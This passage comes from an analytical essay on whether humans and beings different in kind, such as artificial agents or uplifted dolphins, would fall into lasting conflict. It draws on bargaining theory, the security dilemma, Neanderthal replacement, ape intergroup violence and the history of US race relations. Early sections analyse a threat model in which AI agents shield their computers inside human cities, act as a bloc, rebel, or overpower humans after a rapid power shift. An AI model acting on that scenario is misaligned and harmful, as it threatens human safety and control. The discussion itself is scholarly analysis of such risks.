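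Goldstein argues that most of these limits depend on the two sides being alike. An army has a reason to spare the enemy's civilians if it has civilians of its own to protect. Artificial agents might have no civilians, cities or land. Their computers might be inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing other humans.

Fearon doubts that stag hunts explain why wars begin, since two sides that both want the better outcome could talk to each other. Powell also considers this kind of explanation weak. Their objection is weaker once a war has started, because enemies find it harder to talk and have more reason to expect the worst. But enemies still arrange truces and exchange prisoners during wars. An explicit agreement could replace an obvious line, and in a stag hunt neither side would gain by breaking it.

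### The security dilemma

Goldstein assumes that the two sides already have conflicting goals, but groups that want only to be safe can also end up fighting. In a *security dilemma*, what one side does to protect itself makes the other feel threatened, and the other's response leaves both less secure. Political scientists developed the idea for states, which have no government above them. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, Posen (1993) applied it to ethnic groups that suddenly had to defend themselves when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

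Such groups have few tanks or aircraft, so their strength depends on how many members will fight and how committed they are. Anything that unites a group therefore makes it look more dangerous to its neighbours. Each group judges the others by how they behaved the last time nobody restrained them, and much of what it knows about this comes from family stories and politicians' speeches. According to Posen, the danger is greater if some of a group's members live in isolated settlements that only an attack could rescue. It is also greater if one group builds its state and army faster than the others and expects to lose this lead.

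All this was true of the Serbs and Croats in 1991. By Posen's figures, nearly 500,000 Serbs and some 200,000 Croats had died in the Second World War, when Croatia's fascist rulers massacred Serbs and Serbian nationalists killed Croats. Many Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered areas that Serbia could reach only by attacking. The Yugoslav army had begun to impound the heavy weapons stored in Croatia. This gave the Serbs a large advantage, but they could expect it to shrink as Croatia won recognition and allies.

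Posen thought that Russia and Ukraine were less likely to fight. Their peoples had less terrifying memories of each other, many of the Russians in Ukraine lived near the Russian border, and both countries had Soviet nuclear weapons. He warned that if Ukraine gave up these weapons, it would become more nationalist and Russia would become relatively stronger. He also thought Russians might consider a preventive war if Ukraine found powerful allies. Ukraine had given up the weapons by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

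The two peoples were not very different in either case. Serbs and Croats can easily understand each other's speech, and President Vladimir Putin argued in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Somalis, most of whom share a language and a religion, split into warring clans when their government collapsed in 1991. These groups lacked a common authority that could protect them from each other. States always lack one, and Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If he is right, a difference in kind could intensify the dilemma between great powers but could not be its cause.

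Difference might make conflict worse by making each side more suspicious of the other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström describe a *Hobbesian trap*, in which nearly everyone wants only to be safe, but striking first gives an advantage and nobody can tell who is an aggressor. The people who mind war least attack in case they are facing an aggressor. Slightly more peaceful people now have to fear these attackers as well as the real aggressors, so they attack too, and the fear spreads until everyone attacks. This can happen even if real aggressors are very rare, although friendly messages can sometimes prevent it. People who believed that dolphins were treacherous by nature would expect more aggressors from the start, and would probably trust friendly messages less.

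### Limits of the model

The bargaining model suits rivals that can seriously hurt each other. Goldstein therefore leaves out agents far stronger than humans, comparing them to people who step on anthills. The most that B can get in a deal is 1 − p(1 − d), which equals d, the share of the prize that a war would destroy, if A is certain to win. A group that was sure to lose and could destroy only 1 per cent of the prize could keep at most 1 per cent of it, which might be too little to live on. Artificial agents that improved quickly might be evenly matched with humans only briefly. The imbalance that followed could be disastrous for the weaker side, but it would probably lead to a quick defeat or to submission. The conflict would last only if the weaker side could go on resisting.

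The model also treats each side as a single actor. Goldstein replies that artificial agents could act together without a state. They could pool money, vote online and go on strike, or rebel within a weak state as ethnic minorities have done. This shows that they could form a bloc, but not that the two sides would be humans and machines. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, most of his soldiers were Tlaxcalans and other native enemies of the Aztecs, even though the Spaniards were far more foreign to them than the Aztecs were.

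A kind that does not act as a bloc is less likely to go to war as a whole, but it is harder to make peace with. If the dolphins have no common authority, nobody can sign a treaty for all of them or punish those who break it. Posen thinks small armed gangs helped to start the wars in Yugoslavia. Such gangs are hard to control, and their leaders can deny responsibility for what they do.

Rapid power shifts also occur between human states. Goldstein's historical examples of dangerous power shifts are all human, though he thinks no human rival has ever faced an increase in ability as sudden and vast as AI might bring. Russia completed its railway across Siberia in 1904, the year Japan attacked. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began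 as a preventive war.

But power shifts do not always lead to war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines which disputes end in war.

### Difference or speed?

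We can separate the effects of difference from those of rapid change by imagining each without the other. Suppose the dolphins' abilities stop changing after humans uplift them. Humans might misjudge them badly at first, but after a war or a few violent incidents both sides would have experience to judge by. With no shift in power, they would have much less reason to distrust a deal, although they might still fight over a place that gave its owner a military advantage.

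Humans and dolphins would also have some clear focal points. Schelling used the water's edge as an example of a conspicuous boundary, and the two species live on opposite sides of it. Both breathe air, so a ban on gas would protect both, and both have young that take no part in fighting. So Goldstein's argument about missing focal points applies to beings without bodies or territory, not to every being that differs from humans in kind.

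Suppose two human states share a language, a religion and a long history, and one of them will soon have a decisive new weapon. Their similarity does not remove the commitment problem. In the example with two catches, the humans attack because their chance of winning is about to fall from 80 to 30 per cent, and they would also attack if the other side were human.

| Cause | What difference in kind contributes | What rapid change contributes |
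|---|---|---|
| Information failures | Much at first, less as experience builds up | Keeps them going, because old experience stops being a good guide |
| Power shifts | Little directly | Nearly everything |
| Missing focal points | Much for some artificial agents, little for dolphins | Little, though new weapons may have no agreed limits |
| Security dilemma | More suspicion of the other side's motives | More reason to attack before a lead disappears |

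Difference could also worsen commitment problems by removing some of the ways people have made their promises believable. European rulers married their children into rival families, and many rulers gave relatives as hostages. Humans and dolphins could exchange hostages but could not share grandchildren, and an artificial agent that could copy itself might lose nothing by handing over a copy. Other ways of making promises believable, such as courts that both sides obey or trade that both depend on, would not require the two sides to be alike.

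## What happened when humans met other human species?

Our species, which archaeologists call *modern humans*, once shared Europe and Asia with at least two other kinds of human, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, who have both since disappeared. Whether the three were separate species is debatable, because they had fertile children together. By Mayr's definition, they were at most partly reproductively isolated from each other.

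### Dates and descendants

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. According to *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on their origins, their ancestors separated from ours about 700,000 to 825,000 years ago. Modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago, so the two overlapped there for at least 5,000 years. They may not have met everywhere. In Belgium, the dates of bone tools suggest the Neanderthals had gone before modern humans arrived.

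The best date for interbreeding between modern humans and Neanderthals comes from people who lived soon after it. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (*Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, 2024) sequenced the DNA of six modern humans from a cave at Ranis in Germany. A child of a mixed couple inherits whole chromosomes from the Neanderthal parent, and each later generation breaks these into shorter stretches. The researchers estimated from the length of the stretches that the Ranis people lived 56 to 98 generations after the mixing. Radiocarbon dating puts one of them at about 45,000 years ago. At 29 years per generation, this places the mixing 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. A second genome study from 2024, by Iasi and colleagues, gives a range of 43,500 to 50,500 years ago, according to *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*.

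Everyone whose ancestors left Africa gets 2 to 3 per cent of their DNA from this episode. Humans and Neanderthals also interbred at other times. A man from Peștera cu Oase in Romania and four people from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria probably had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 10 to 20 generations. But five large regions of the genome contain no Neanderthal DNA in people today, and most of these gaps had formed by the time of the Ranis people. Natural selection probably removed Neanderthal genes from these regions because they harmed the descendants of mixed couples.

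Researchers know much less about the Denisovans. Geneticists identified them in 2010 from a finger bone in Denisova Cave in Siberia, and in 2025 Chinese researchers matched a skull from Harbin to them. Denisovans mixed with Neanderthals too. One girl from the cave, who lived about 90,000 years ago, had a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father. People in New Guinea and Australia today get a few per cent of their ancestry from Denisovans. As Sümer and colleagues point out, every population with Denisovan ancestry also has the shared Neanderthal DNA, so modern humans must have mixed with Denisovans later than with Neanderthals. Nobody knows when the last Denisovans died or why.

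### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Researchers have proposed that modern humans killed the Neanderthals, took their food or absorbed them, or that the Neanderthals died out because of inbreeding or climate. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

*Inbreeding* has recently lost support as an explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Neanderthals were few, with estimates ranging from 5,000 to 70,000 people, and those from the Altai Mountains of Siberia show signs of mating between close relatives. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) found no such signs in DNA from 27 of the last Neanderthals in Belgium and France. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. The modern humans at Ranis belonged to a population of only a few hundred, and the best-preserved genomes from it show about as much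 inbreeding as that of a Neanderthal from Croatia.

Neanderthals had survived earlier cold periods before the climate changed sharply between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) describes how their range shrank and then expanded again from south-western France around 65,000 years ago. This recovery left them genetically very uniform. The later climate changes may have weakened them again, but they don't explain why Neanderthals failed to recover the second time, when modern humans were living nearby.

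*Competition for food* could have eliminated Neanderthals without any fighting, as the competition equations show for species with similar needs. The tools that the two species made in the Levant before the replacement are indistinguishable, which weakens the usual argument that modern humans won because they had better tools, language or planning. New tools and art spread in Europe around the time of the replacement, and in many places the population grew two- to tenfold. This burst of invention came after the two species met, so it could be a result of the contact instead of the reason modern humans won.

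*Absorption* would mean that the two species interbred so much that one disappeared into the other. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) treats modern humans as an endless supply of newcomers joining small Neanderthal communities. For example, if newcomers made up 5 per cent of each generation, the Neanderthal share of a community's ancestry would fall to 95 per cent after one generation and to about 10 per cent (0.95⁴⁵) after 45 generations, or little more than a thousand years.

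If modern human groups had widely absorbed Neanderthals, some of the last Neanderthals should have had modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in the Neanderthals they studied. Their sample comes from one corner of Europe, where the two species may never have met, so it doesn't rule out absorption elsewhere. So far, though, the known descendants of recent mixing in Europe all come from modern human groups.

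### Could chance have been enough?

Most of these explanations assume that Neanderthals had some weakness or that modern humans had some special strength. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked what would have happened if neither species had an advantage.

Their model has two regions, Africa and Europe (which includes the Levant). Each has room for a fixed number of bands. At the start, every band in Africa is modern human and every band in Europe is Neanderthal. Then the same steps repeat until one species is extinct:

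1. One band, picked at random, dies out. Its species makes no difference.
2. Occasionally, a new band arrives in Europe from Africa. In the main simulations this happens once every ten steps on average.
3. A copy of another band takes over the empty territory. The model picks this band at random from those in the region and any new arrival.

Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. A band arriving from Africa has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a territory that becomes empty. If it does, there is a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually occupy all of Europe, the same chance that any Neanderthal band has. So about one arrival in 10,000 succeeds. But if modern humans die out in Europe, more will come from Africa, while Neanderthals who die out are gone for good, so given enough time, modern humans are certain to replace them.

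Kolodny and Feldman also ran simulations in which Neanderthals could migrate to Africa. When Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe and equal numbers moved each way, Neanderthals took over in only about one simulation in ten. The larger population has an advantage because its migrants enter a smaller region, where they can take over more easily, and because its own region is harder to take over.

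To compare the model with archaeology, the researchers assumed that the species had overlapped for 12,000 years and asked whether chance could have led one to replace the other in that time. If 5,000 people lived in Europe in bands of 50, it could have, as long as each territory changed hands at least once every 500 years. They consider a slower rate unlikely. In another version of the model, bands could take over only neighbouring territories. With 500 bands, each territory typically changed hands 694 times, mostly between bands of the same species and only about 14 times between species.

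The result is less surprising than it sounds, because in the main version of the model only modern humans are joined by new arrivals. Estimates of the Neanderthal population differ more than tenfold, so many histories would pass the test. The model also leaves out interbreeding, which we know took place. Kolodny and Feldman think real differences between the species probably affected survival, but in such small populations a slight advantage could have mattered less than luck.

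The model is also compatible with violence. A band might die out because another band killed its members. "No advantage" means only that modern humans did not win such fights more often than Neanderthals did.

Kolodny and Feldman suggested looking for false starts, in which modern humans became common in Europe and then declined. These would be very unlikely if modern humans had a strong advantage. The Ranis people and the man from Oase seem to have left no descendants. This is only weak evidence for the model, because even a species with a large advantage could lose a few small groups of pioneers.

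### Wounds and butchered bones

The best-known possible victim of violence between the species is Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man from a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. A sharp object cut into one of his left ribs, and the bone had begun to heal, so he lived for at least some weeks after the injury. In 2009 Steven Churchill and colleagues tested stone points on animal carcasses and concluded that a light, thrown spear best matched the wound. Archaeologists usually associate such weapons with modern humans. But Churchill's team could not exclude an accident or an attack by another Neanderthal, and the date of the remains is too uncertain to establish that modern humans were in the area. Even if a modern human threw the spear, the wound would be evidence of only one fight.

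The remains from the Troisième caverne at Goyet in Belgium are better evidence of killing. *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2025) describes 101 Neanderthal bones and teeth, between about 41,000 and 45,000 years old. Nearly a third have cutmarks or other damage from butchery. Someone stripped off the flesh, broke the bones for marrow and used some to sharpen stone tools, just as they did with the horses and reindeer in the same cave.

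The bones came from at least six individuals: four women or adolescent girls, a boy of roughly 6 to 12 and a newborn boy. Cosnefroy and colleagues made 10,000 random draws of six people from populations with different mortality patterns. Fewer than 2 per cent of the draws produced this mixture, so whoever did this probably chose women and children. The women were also short and lightly built for Neanderthals, and the chemistry of the bones suggests the group came from elsewhere. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no close relatives among the victims they could test, and the baby's mother was not one of the women.

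This evidence suggests that the attackers treated their victims as outsiders, but it does not identify the attackers. *Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* raises the possibility that they were local Neanderthals or an unknown group of modern humans. Modern humans were already in Germany, but archaeologists have found none of their tools from this period in Belgium. Neanderthals also ate each other at Moula-Guercy in France, long before modern humans settled in Europe. The attackers at Goyet were therefore more likely to be Neanderthals.

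No killing between the species has been confirmed, so the claim that Neanderthals were the victims of a war between species is a guess. The lack of a confirmed killing is also weak evidence of peace, because very few skeletons survive and many fatal wounds never touch bone.

### Chimpanzees and gorillas

Chimpanzees and gorillas offer a second comparison, and researchers can watch them meet. The two share much of their range in central Africa and eat many of the same fruits. Their lineages split around eight million years ago, about ten times as long ago as ours split from the Neanderthals'.

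*Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes a community of about 45 chimpanzees in Loango National Park, Gabon. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers saw these chimpanzees meet gorillas nine times, always peacefully, and twice the two species fed in the same tree. In February 2019, a party of chimpanzees returning from a patrol came upon five gorillas. About nine chimpanzees surrounded the silverback (the adult male leader) and drove him off, and others took an infant, which died. That December, 27 chimpanzees confronted seven gorillas in a tree and killed another infant. The two encounters lasted 52 and 79 minutes.

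The chimpanzees were probably not just hunting. They screamed and displayed long before the infants died, whereas hunting chimpanzees usually start quietly, and they ate only the second infant. Southern and colleagues think food may have been the cause, because fruit was scarce in both months and the two species' diets overlapped heavily. The two shared meals took place in April, when the overlap was lower. The attacks also resembled attacks on neighbouring chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees may have treated the gorillas as another rival group. The observers may have contributed to the December attack, since the silverback was not used to people and fled soon after noticing them.

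In the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo, chimpanzees and gorillas got along much better. *Study reports first evidence of social relationships between chimpanzees and gorillas* (Ogliore, 2022) describes observations by Crickette Sanz and colleagues from 1999 to 2020. They recorded 285 associations between the species in that time, nearly all of them tolerant or friendly, according to *Interspecific Interactions between Sympatric Apes* (Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe). In about a third, the apes fed in the same tree. Young gorillas travelled more than 300 metres from their group to join chimpanzees, and some apes sought out the same individual of the other species over several years. The young of both species played together, though they seemed to do so less as they grew up.

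Sanz had expected chimpanzees and gorillas to avoid each other. Her team suggests that early human species may also have mostly tolerated each other, contrary to the old assumption that one would always drive out the other. That is plausible, but relations can vary greatly even between the same two species, as the difference between Goualougo and Loango shows.

### Chimpanzees against chimpanzees

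Chimpanzees are far more dangerous to each other. In *Killer species* (2004), the primatologist Richard Wrangham writes that encounters between neighbouring communities are never friendly. Researchers had seen or suspected 46 killings between communities in a combined 145 or so years of observation at five sites. Counting only the more certain cases, about 140 in every 100,000 chimpanzees died this way each year, compared with Wrangham's figure of 165 for deaths in war among hunter-gatherers.

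These victims were strangers, or nearly so, but at Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees have been killing former companions. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 years of observations of the largest known community of wild chimpanzees. For two decades its members mixed freely. In 2014, several adult males who may have linked its western and central clusters died, and in 2015, as the males' ranking changed, the clusters began to avoid each other. By 2018 they were separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the western one and 107 in the central one. Over the next seven years, the smaller group attacked the larger one 24 times and killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants.

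| Place | Who met | Years | Encounters recorded | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loango | Chimpanzees and gorillas | 2014–2019 | 11 | 2 infant gorillas |
| Goualougo | Chimpanzees and gorillas | 1999–2020 | 285 | None reported |
| Ngogo | Two halves of a chimpanzee community | 2018–2024 | 24 attacks | At least 24 |
| Gombe, Tanzania | Two halves of a chimpanzee community | Four years in the 1970s | Not counted | 7 |

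Researchers counted friendly meetings at some sites and only attacks at others, so the rows are not rates. Even so, the worst violence was between animals of the same kind. A likely reason is that neighbouring chimpanzees compete with each other for territory, food and mates, while gorillas compete with chimpanzees only for some of the food.

Sandel argues in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) that if chimpanzees can become deadly enemies without language, ethnicity or ideology, these may be secondary causes of human conflict. The split at Ngogo shows that lethal conflict can last for years without any difference in kind, but not that such differences add nothing among humans, who can teach their grandchildren whom to hate. Bonobos, though, are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and De Dreu and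 Triki (2022) cite them in *Intergroup conflict* as an example of cooperation between groups.

Unlike most human conflicts, the chimpanzee split that Jane Goodall reported at Gombe ended with one side killing all six males of the other (Live Science, *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*). Some scientists doubt that this was natural because researchers had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees, but nobody fed those at Ngogo.

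### Agreements and institutions

Contact between species has led to mating, tolerance, killing and replacement. The Neanderthals disappeared after thousands of years of contact, but there is no proof of a war. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that two intelligent species must always fight, but it does not show that they can share a territory indefinitely, since only one human species is left.

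The evidence also shows very little about institutions, which matter a great deal in theories of bargaining and of peace between ethnic groups. Chimpanzees patrol their borders, but they cannot negotiate a new one or promise to punish a member who kills a gorilla. Neanderthals and modern humans may have been able to do both. Two bands might have agreed to hunt in different valleys, traded stone or married into each other's families without necessarily leaving a trace. Even the interbreeding is ambiguous, because a child has the same genes whether its parents' families were allied or one parent had captured the other.

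Neither species could have acted as a single side. Both lived in small bands scattered over a continent, with no known authority above them. The 5,000 years spanned about 200 generations, so probably nobody at the time knew that one species was replacing the other.

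## Were past predictions of permanent conflict between races right?

Human races do not differ in kind. People of any two races can have children together, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin estimated in 1972 that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations, not between them. But influential Americans believed that Black and white people differed by nature, built laws on this belief, and predicted what would happen if slavery ended. Their predictions were published, so we can compare them with two centuries of events.

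### Jefferson's reasons

Thomas Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people in his lifetime, but in the 1780s he supported a plan to end slavery in Virginia gradually. Under the plan, which he describes in Query XIV of *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), the state would free every slave born after the law passed. The children would live with their parents for some years and then learn farming or a trade at public expense. Virginia would send the women at 18 and the men at 21 to a colony elsewhere, with tools, weapons and farm animals. The state would protect the colony until it could protect itself, and would bring in an equal number of white settlers to replace the people it had sent away.

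Jefferson argued that freed people could not stay as citizens. He cited white people's "deep rooted prejudices", Black people's "ten thousand recollections" of their injuries, the new provocations he expected, and "the real distinctions which nature has made". He thought these would divide the state into parties and cause upheavals that would probably end only when one race had exterminated the other.

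Of the reasons Jefferson gave for expecting conflict, only the supposed natural distinctions between the races amount to a difference in kind. The others, which were prejudice, bad memories and new provocations, could divide any two peoples after a long injustice. His evidence for natural distinctions was poor. He thought Black people equal to whites in memory but much inferior in reason and imagination, and he dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, who had published a book while she was a slave in Boston. He argued that slavery was not the cause, because Roman slaves had endured worse and still produced writers such as Epictetus and Terence. Yet he also noted that Romans used slaves to tutor their children, which nobody could have done with slaves who were kept from learning. When slaves stole, Jefferson blamed their situation, since people have little reason to respect property laws that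 don't protect them. He did not apply the same reasoning to their lack of schooling, though he did call their inferiority "a suspicion only".

Jefferson also wanted freed people "removed beyond the reach of mixture". Racial mixture was already common in Virginia, and most historians now believe that he fathered the children of Sally Hemings, one of his slaves.

### Tocqueville's forecast

The French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, explained in *Democracy in America* (1835) how colour could make a conflict last. Freed slaves in ancient Rome looked like other Romans, so after a while nobody could tell who was descended from slaves. In America, colour reminded people of slavery, and the memory of slavery made white people despise the colour. He therefore expected the prejudice to outlast slavery.

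Tocqueville thought this had already happened in the North, where prejudice seemed stronger in the states that had abolished slavery than in those that kept it. Black men could vote in most of the free states but risked their lives if they tried. Black and white people had separate schools, churches and graves. In the South, a master was not afraid to be familiar with a slave, because he could put the slave back in his place at any moment. Tocqueville thought Northern whites kept their distance because the law no longer marked their rank.

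Tocqueville concluded that the two races must "wholly part or wholly mingle", and he expected neither. He thought freed slaves would learn enough to resent being denied civil rights, and would then become enemies of the whites. Tajfel and Turner later found a similar pattern among subordinate groups in several countries. Tocqueville expected a war in the South, which white people would win if the United States stayed together. If the country broke up, he thought Black people along the Gulf coast might drive the whites out. He called the danger inevitable "however remote it may be", so no period of peace could prove him wrong.

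Tocqueville hated slavery, but this kind of forecast was useful to people who defended it. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Reconstruction In America* quotes a December 1860 letter in which Stephen Hale, an Alabama official, urged Kentucky to leave the Union. Hale argued against freeing the slaves by warning that either the races would then mix or one would exterminate the other. Jefferson had earlier used the same prediction to argue for sending freed slaves away.

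### Removal to Africa

The American Colonization Society, formed in 1817, tried to carry out the kind of removal Jefferson had proposed, although it sent mainly people who were already free. Congress gave it $100,000 in 1819, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *American Colonization Society*, and its first ship left the next year with 88 emigrants. In 1822 the society founded a colony on the West African coast, which became the independent country of Liberia in 1847.

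Tocqueville saw that the American Colonization Society could not send people to Africa fast enough to offset the growth of the Black population. In twelve years it had sent 2,500 people, while about 700,000 Black children had been born in the United States. He argued that if the government bought slaves to send them away, their price would rise as they became scarcer, and if it took them by force, the South would resist. By 1867, according to the Library of Congress, the society had sent just over 13,000 people, equal to about 0.3 per cent of the country's 1860 Black population of 4.4 million.

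Most Black leaders opposed the scheme. David Walker, who sold used clothes in Boston, attacked it in his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* (1829). He argued that slaveholders wanted free Black people gone because slaves who saw them would want freedom too, and that Black Americans had earned a right to the country by their labour. He urged Black readers to buy Jefferson's book and refute it themselves. Walker also predicted that if white people treated Black people as fellow human beings, both would forget the past and live happily together.

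In August 1862 President Abraham Lincoln told a group of Black visitors that both races suffered from living together, and suggested that Black people should leave the country. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the best-known Black abolitionist, replied in his magazine that this was like a horse thief blaming the theft on the existence of the horse. He thought that if Africans had arrived as free immigrants, like the Germans and the Irish, white Americans would not have hated them.

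Some Black Americans did want to emigrate, especially when life in the South became more dangerous. The Colored Conventions Project's *Stake Claim or Take Flight* reports that many Black southerners chose Liberia after the Civil War so that they could govern themselves. But by then the society had little money to send them.

Removal also led to a new division in Liberia. The settlers and their descendants, who were only a few per cent of the population, controlled the government until a coup in 1980. They denied citizenship to the indigenous peoples until 1904. In 1930 an international commission found that Liberian officials had used forced labour. Both groups were of African descent, so the settlers' rule did not depend on race.

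### After slavery

A civil war did end slavery, but it was not the war between races Tocqueville had expected. At least 620,000 soldiers died between 1861 and 1865. Most soldiers on both sides were white, and about 180,000 Black men fought in the Union army.

The freed slaves did not take the revenge Jefferson had feared. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, most were willing to live peacefully beside their former owners, and by 1868 more than 80 per cent of eligible Black men had registered to vote. During this period, called Reconstruction, federal troops occupied the South, new constitutional amendments made former slaves citizens, and Black men won seats in state legislatures and in Congress.

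White southerners used violence to reverse these changes. In November 1865, 125 freedmen in Columbus, Georgia, begged the army not to leave because local people had already killed several freedmen. The Equal Justice Initiative has documented at least 2,000 lynchings of Black people from 1865 to 1876, or about 170 a year, and more than 4,400 from 1877 to 1950, or about 60 a year. The organisation campaigns for racial justice, but its totals are more likely too low than too high because many killings left no record.

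Much of this violence had a political purpose. In 1870 South Carolina had 415,814 Black people and 289,667 white people, according to a note in a later English edition of Tocqueville. Black voters could have chosen the state's government in a fair election. Armed groups attacked voters and officials until white Democrats regained control of the Southern states, and in 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Republican governments there.

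The Southern states then made exclusion legal. From 1890 they adopted new constitutions that imposed taxes and literacy tests designed to stop Black men from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages in 1896, and Southern law came to require separate schools, hospitals and cemeteries, much like those Tocqueville had seen in the North.

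The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in public places and discrimination in jobs, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 sent federal officials to register voters where local officials had refused. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent to 60 per cent by 1967.

Jefferson was wrong about extermination. The Black population grew from 4.4 million in 1860 to 15 million by 1950, despite the lynchings. But he was right that prejudice would outlast slavery, and Tocqueville was right that it would worsen in the South after abolition. Neither foresaw a century in which one race dominated the other by law and terror without a general war. Legal segregation lasted about seventy years, although Tocqueville thought any arrangement between slavery and full mixing would soon collapse.

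### Marriage and money

Virginia first restricted marriage between races in 1691. Virginia and fifteen other states still banned such marriages in 1967, when the Supreme Court overturned the bans in *Loving v. Virginia* (Women's Institute for Science, Equity and Race, *Equality Without Exceptions*). Public opinion changed slowly. When Gallup first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, 4 per cent did. Approval was 36 per cent in 1978, 64 per cent in 1997 and 94 per cent in 2021 (Gallup 2021).

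People's behaviour has changed less than their answers. The Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* reports that 3 per cent of newlyweds in 1967 had a spouse of another race or ethnicity, and 17 per cent did in 2015. Among Black newlyweds, the share rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to 18 per cent in 2015. That share had reached 20 per cent by 2019, according to Working Immigrants' *Racial and ethnic mixing is up, better identified* (2022).

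Black people made up about 16 per cent of newlyweds and unmarried adults in 2015. If race had not affected whom people met and married, about 84 per cent of Black newlyweds would have had a spouse of another race or ethnicity, more than four times the actual share. By Pew Research Center's figures, marriages between one Black and one white person were about 2 per cent of all new marriages that year. Tocqueville was right that the two races would not mix quickly, but they have come to live under the same laws anyway.

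They are also still very unequal in wealth. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) gives the median wealth of white and Black households since 1989. The ratios in the table follow from these figures.

| Year | White households | Black households | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $179,500 | $10,100 | 18 to 1 |
| 2001 | $224,900 | $35,500 | 6 to 1 |
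| 2013 | $197,700 | $18,400 | 11 to 1 |
| 2022 | $311,900 | $49,100 | 6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $332,100 | $36,800 | 9 to 1 |

The gap is wider than it was in the 1990s, when the ratio was 6 or 7 to 1. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), based on the same survey, found that the median income of Black families fell between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while the median for all families rose 7 per cent.

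Inequality can continue without much hostility, because parents pass wealth on to their children. A family that could not get a mortgage in 1950 had no house to leave to its children in 1990. But inequality gives the two groups reason to disagree about who should pay for any policy to reduce it.

### Haiti and Jamaica

Tocqueville wrote that wherever Black people had been stronger, they had destroyed white people. He was probably thinking of Haiti, where slavery did end in a war of destruction.

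In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had nearly half a million slaves, about 30,000 white people, and almost as many free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves. The slaves rebelled that August. In 1793 French officials, who needed soldiers to fight Spain and Britain, abolished slavery in the colony. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, became its ruler. He invited white planters to return to their estates and made the former slaves work there for a share of the crop. This labour system was harsh, but Black and white people were living in the colony under a Black governor and without slavery.

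Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to take back control of the colony that became Haiti. The army's commander, Charles Leclerc, promised that nobody would be enslaved again. Many Black officers joined him, but they changed sides when they learned that France was restoring slavery on Guadeloupe, and the war became one of extermination. That October, Leclerc told Napoleon that the French must kill all the Black people in the mountains except children under twelve. The French lost, and in 1804 Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the French who remained. Historians usually estimate that between 3,000 and 5,000 died, including women and children who had never owned a slave.

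This was a severe commitment problem. The former slaves might have accepted French rule without slavery, but after Guadeloupe they could not believe any French promise to leave them free. Each side chose its victims only partly by colour. Dessalines spared Polish soldiers who had deserted the French army, as well as some German settlers. The constitution of 1805 made them citizens, while barring other white men from owning land, and declared that all Haitians, including these Poles and Germans, would be known as Black.

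Jamaica had the same difference in colour and a similar imbalance in numbers, with Black people outnumbering white people by more than ten to one. Tocqueville thought it extremely probable that white people throughout the West Indies would be "subdued". But the British Parliament ended slavery in Jamaica in the 1830s and compensated slave owners, and no war of extermination followed. The worst violence came in 1865, when protesters at Morant Bay killed about twenty people and troops killed more than 400 in response.

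Jamaica differed from Haiti in other ways, including its smaller size and the presence of British troops. Still, the most obvious difference is that the government in London imposed abolition and did not try to reverse it. Tocqueville himself remarked that the planters would never have passed an abolition law if they had governed themselves.

### Colour or exclusion?

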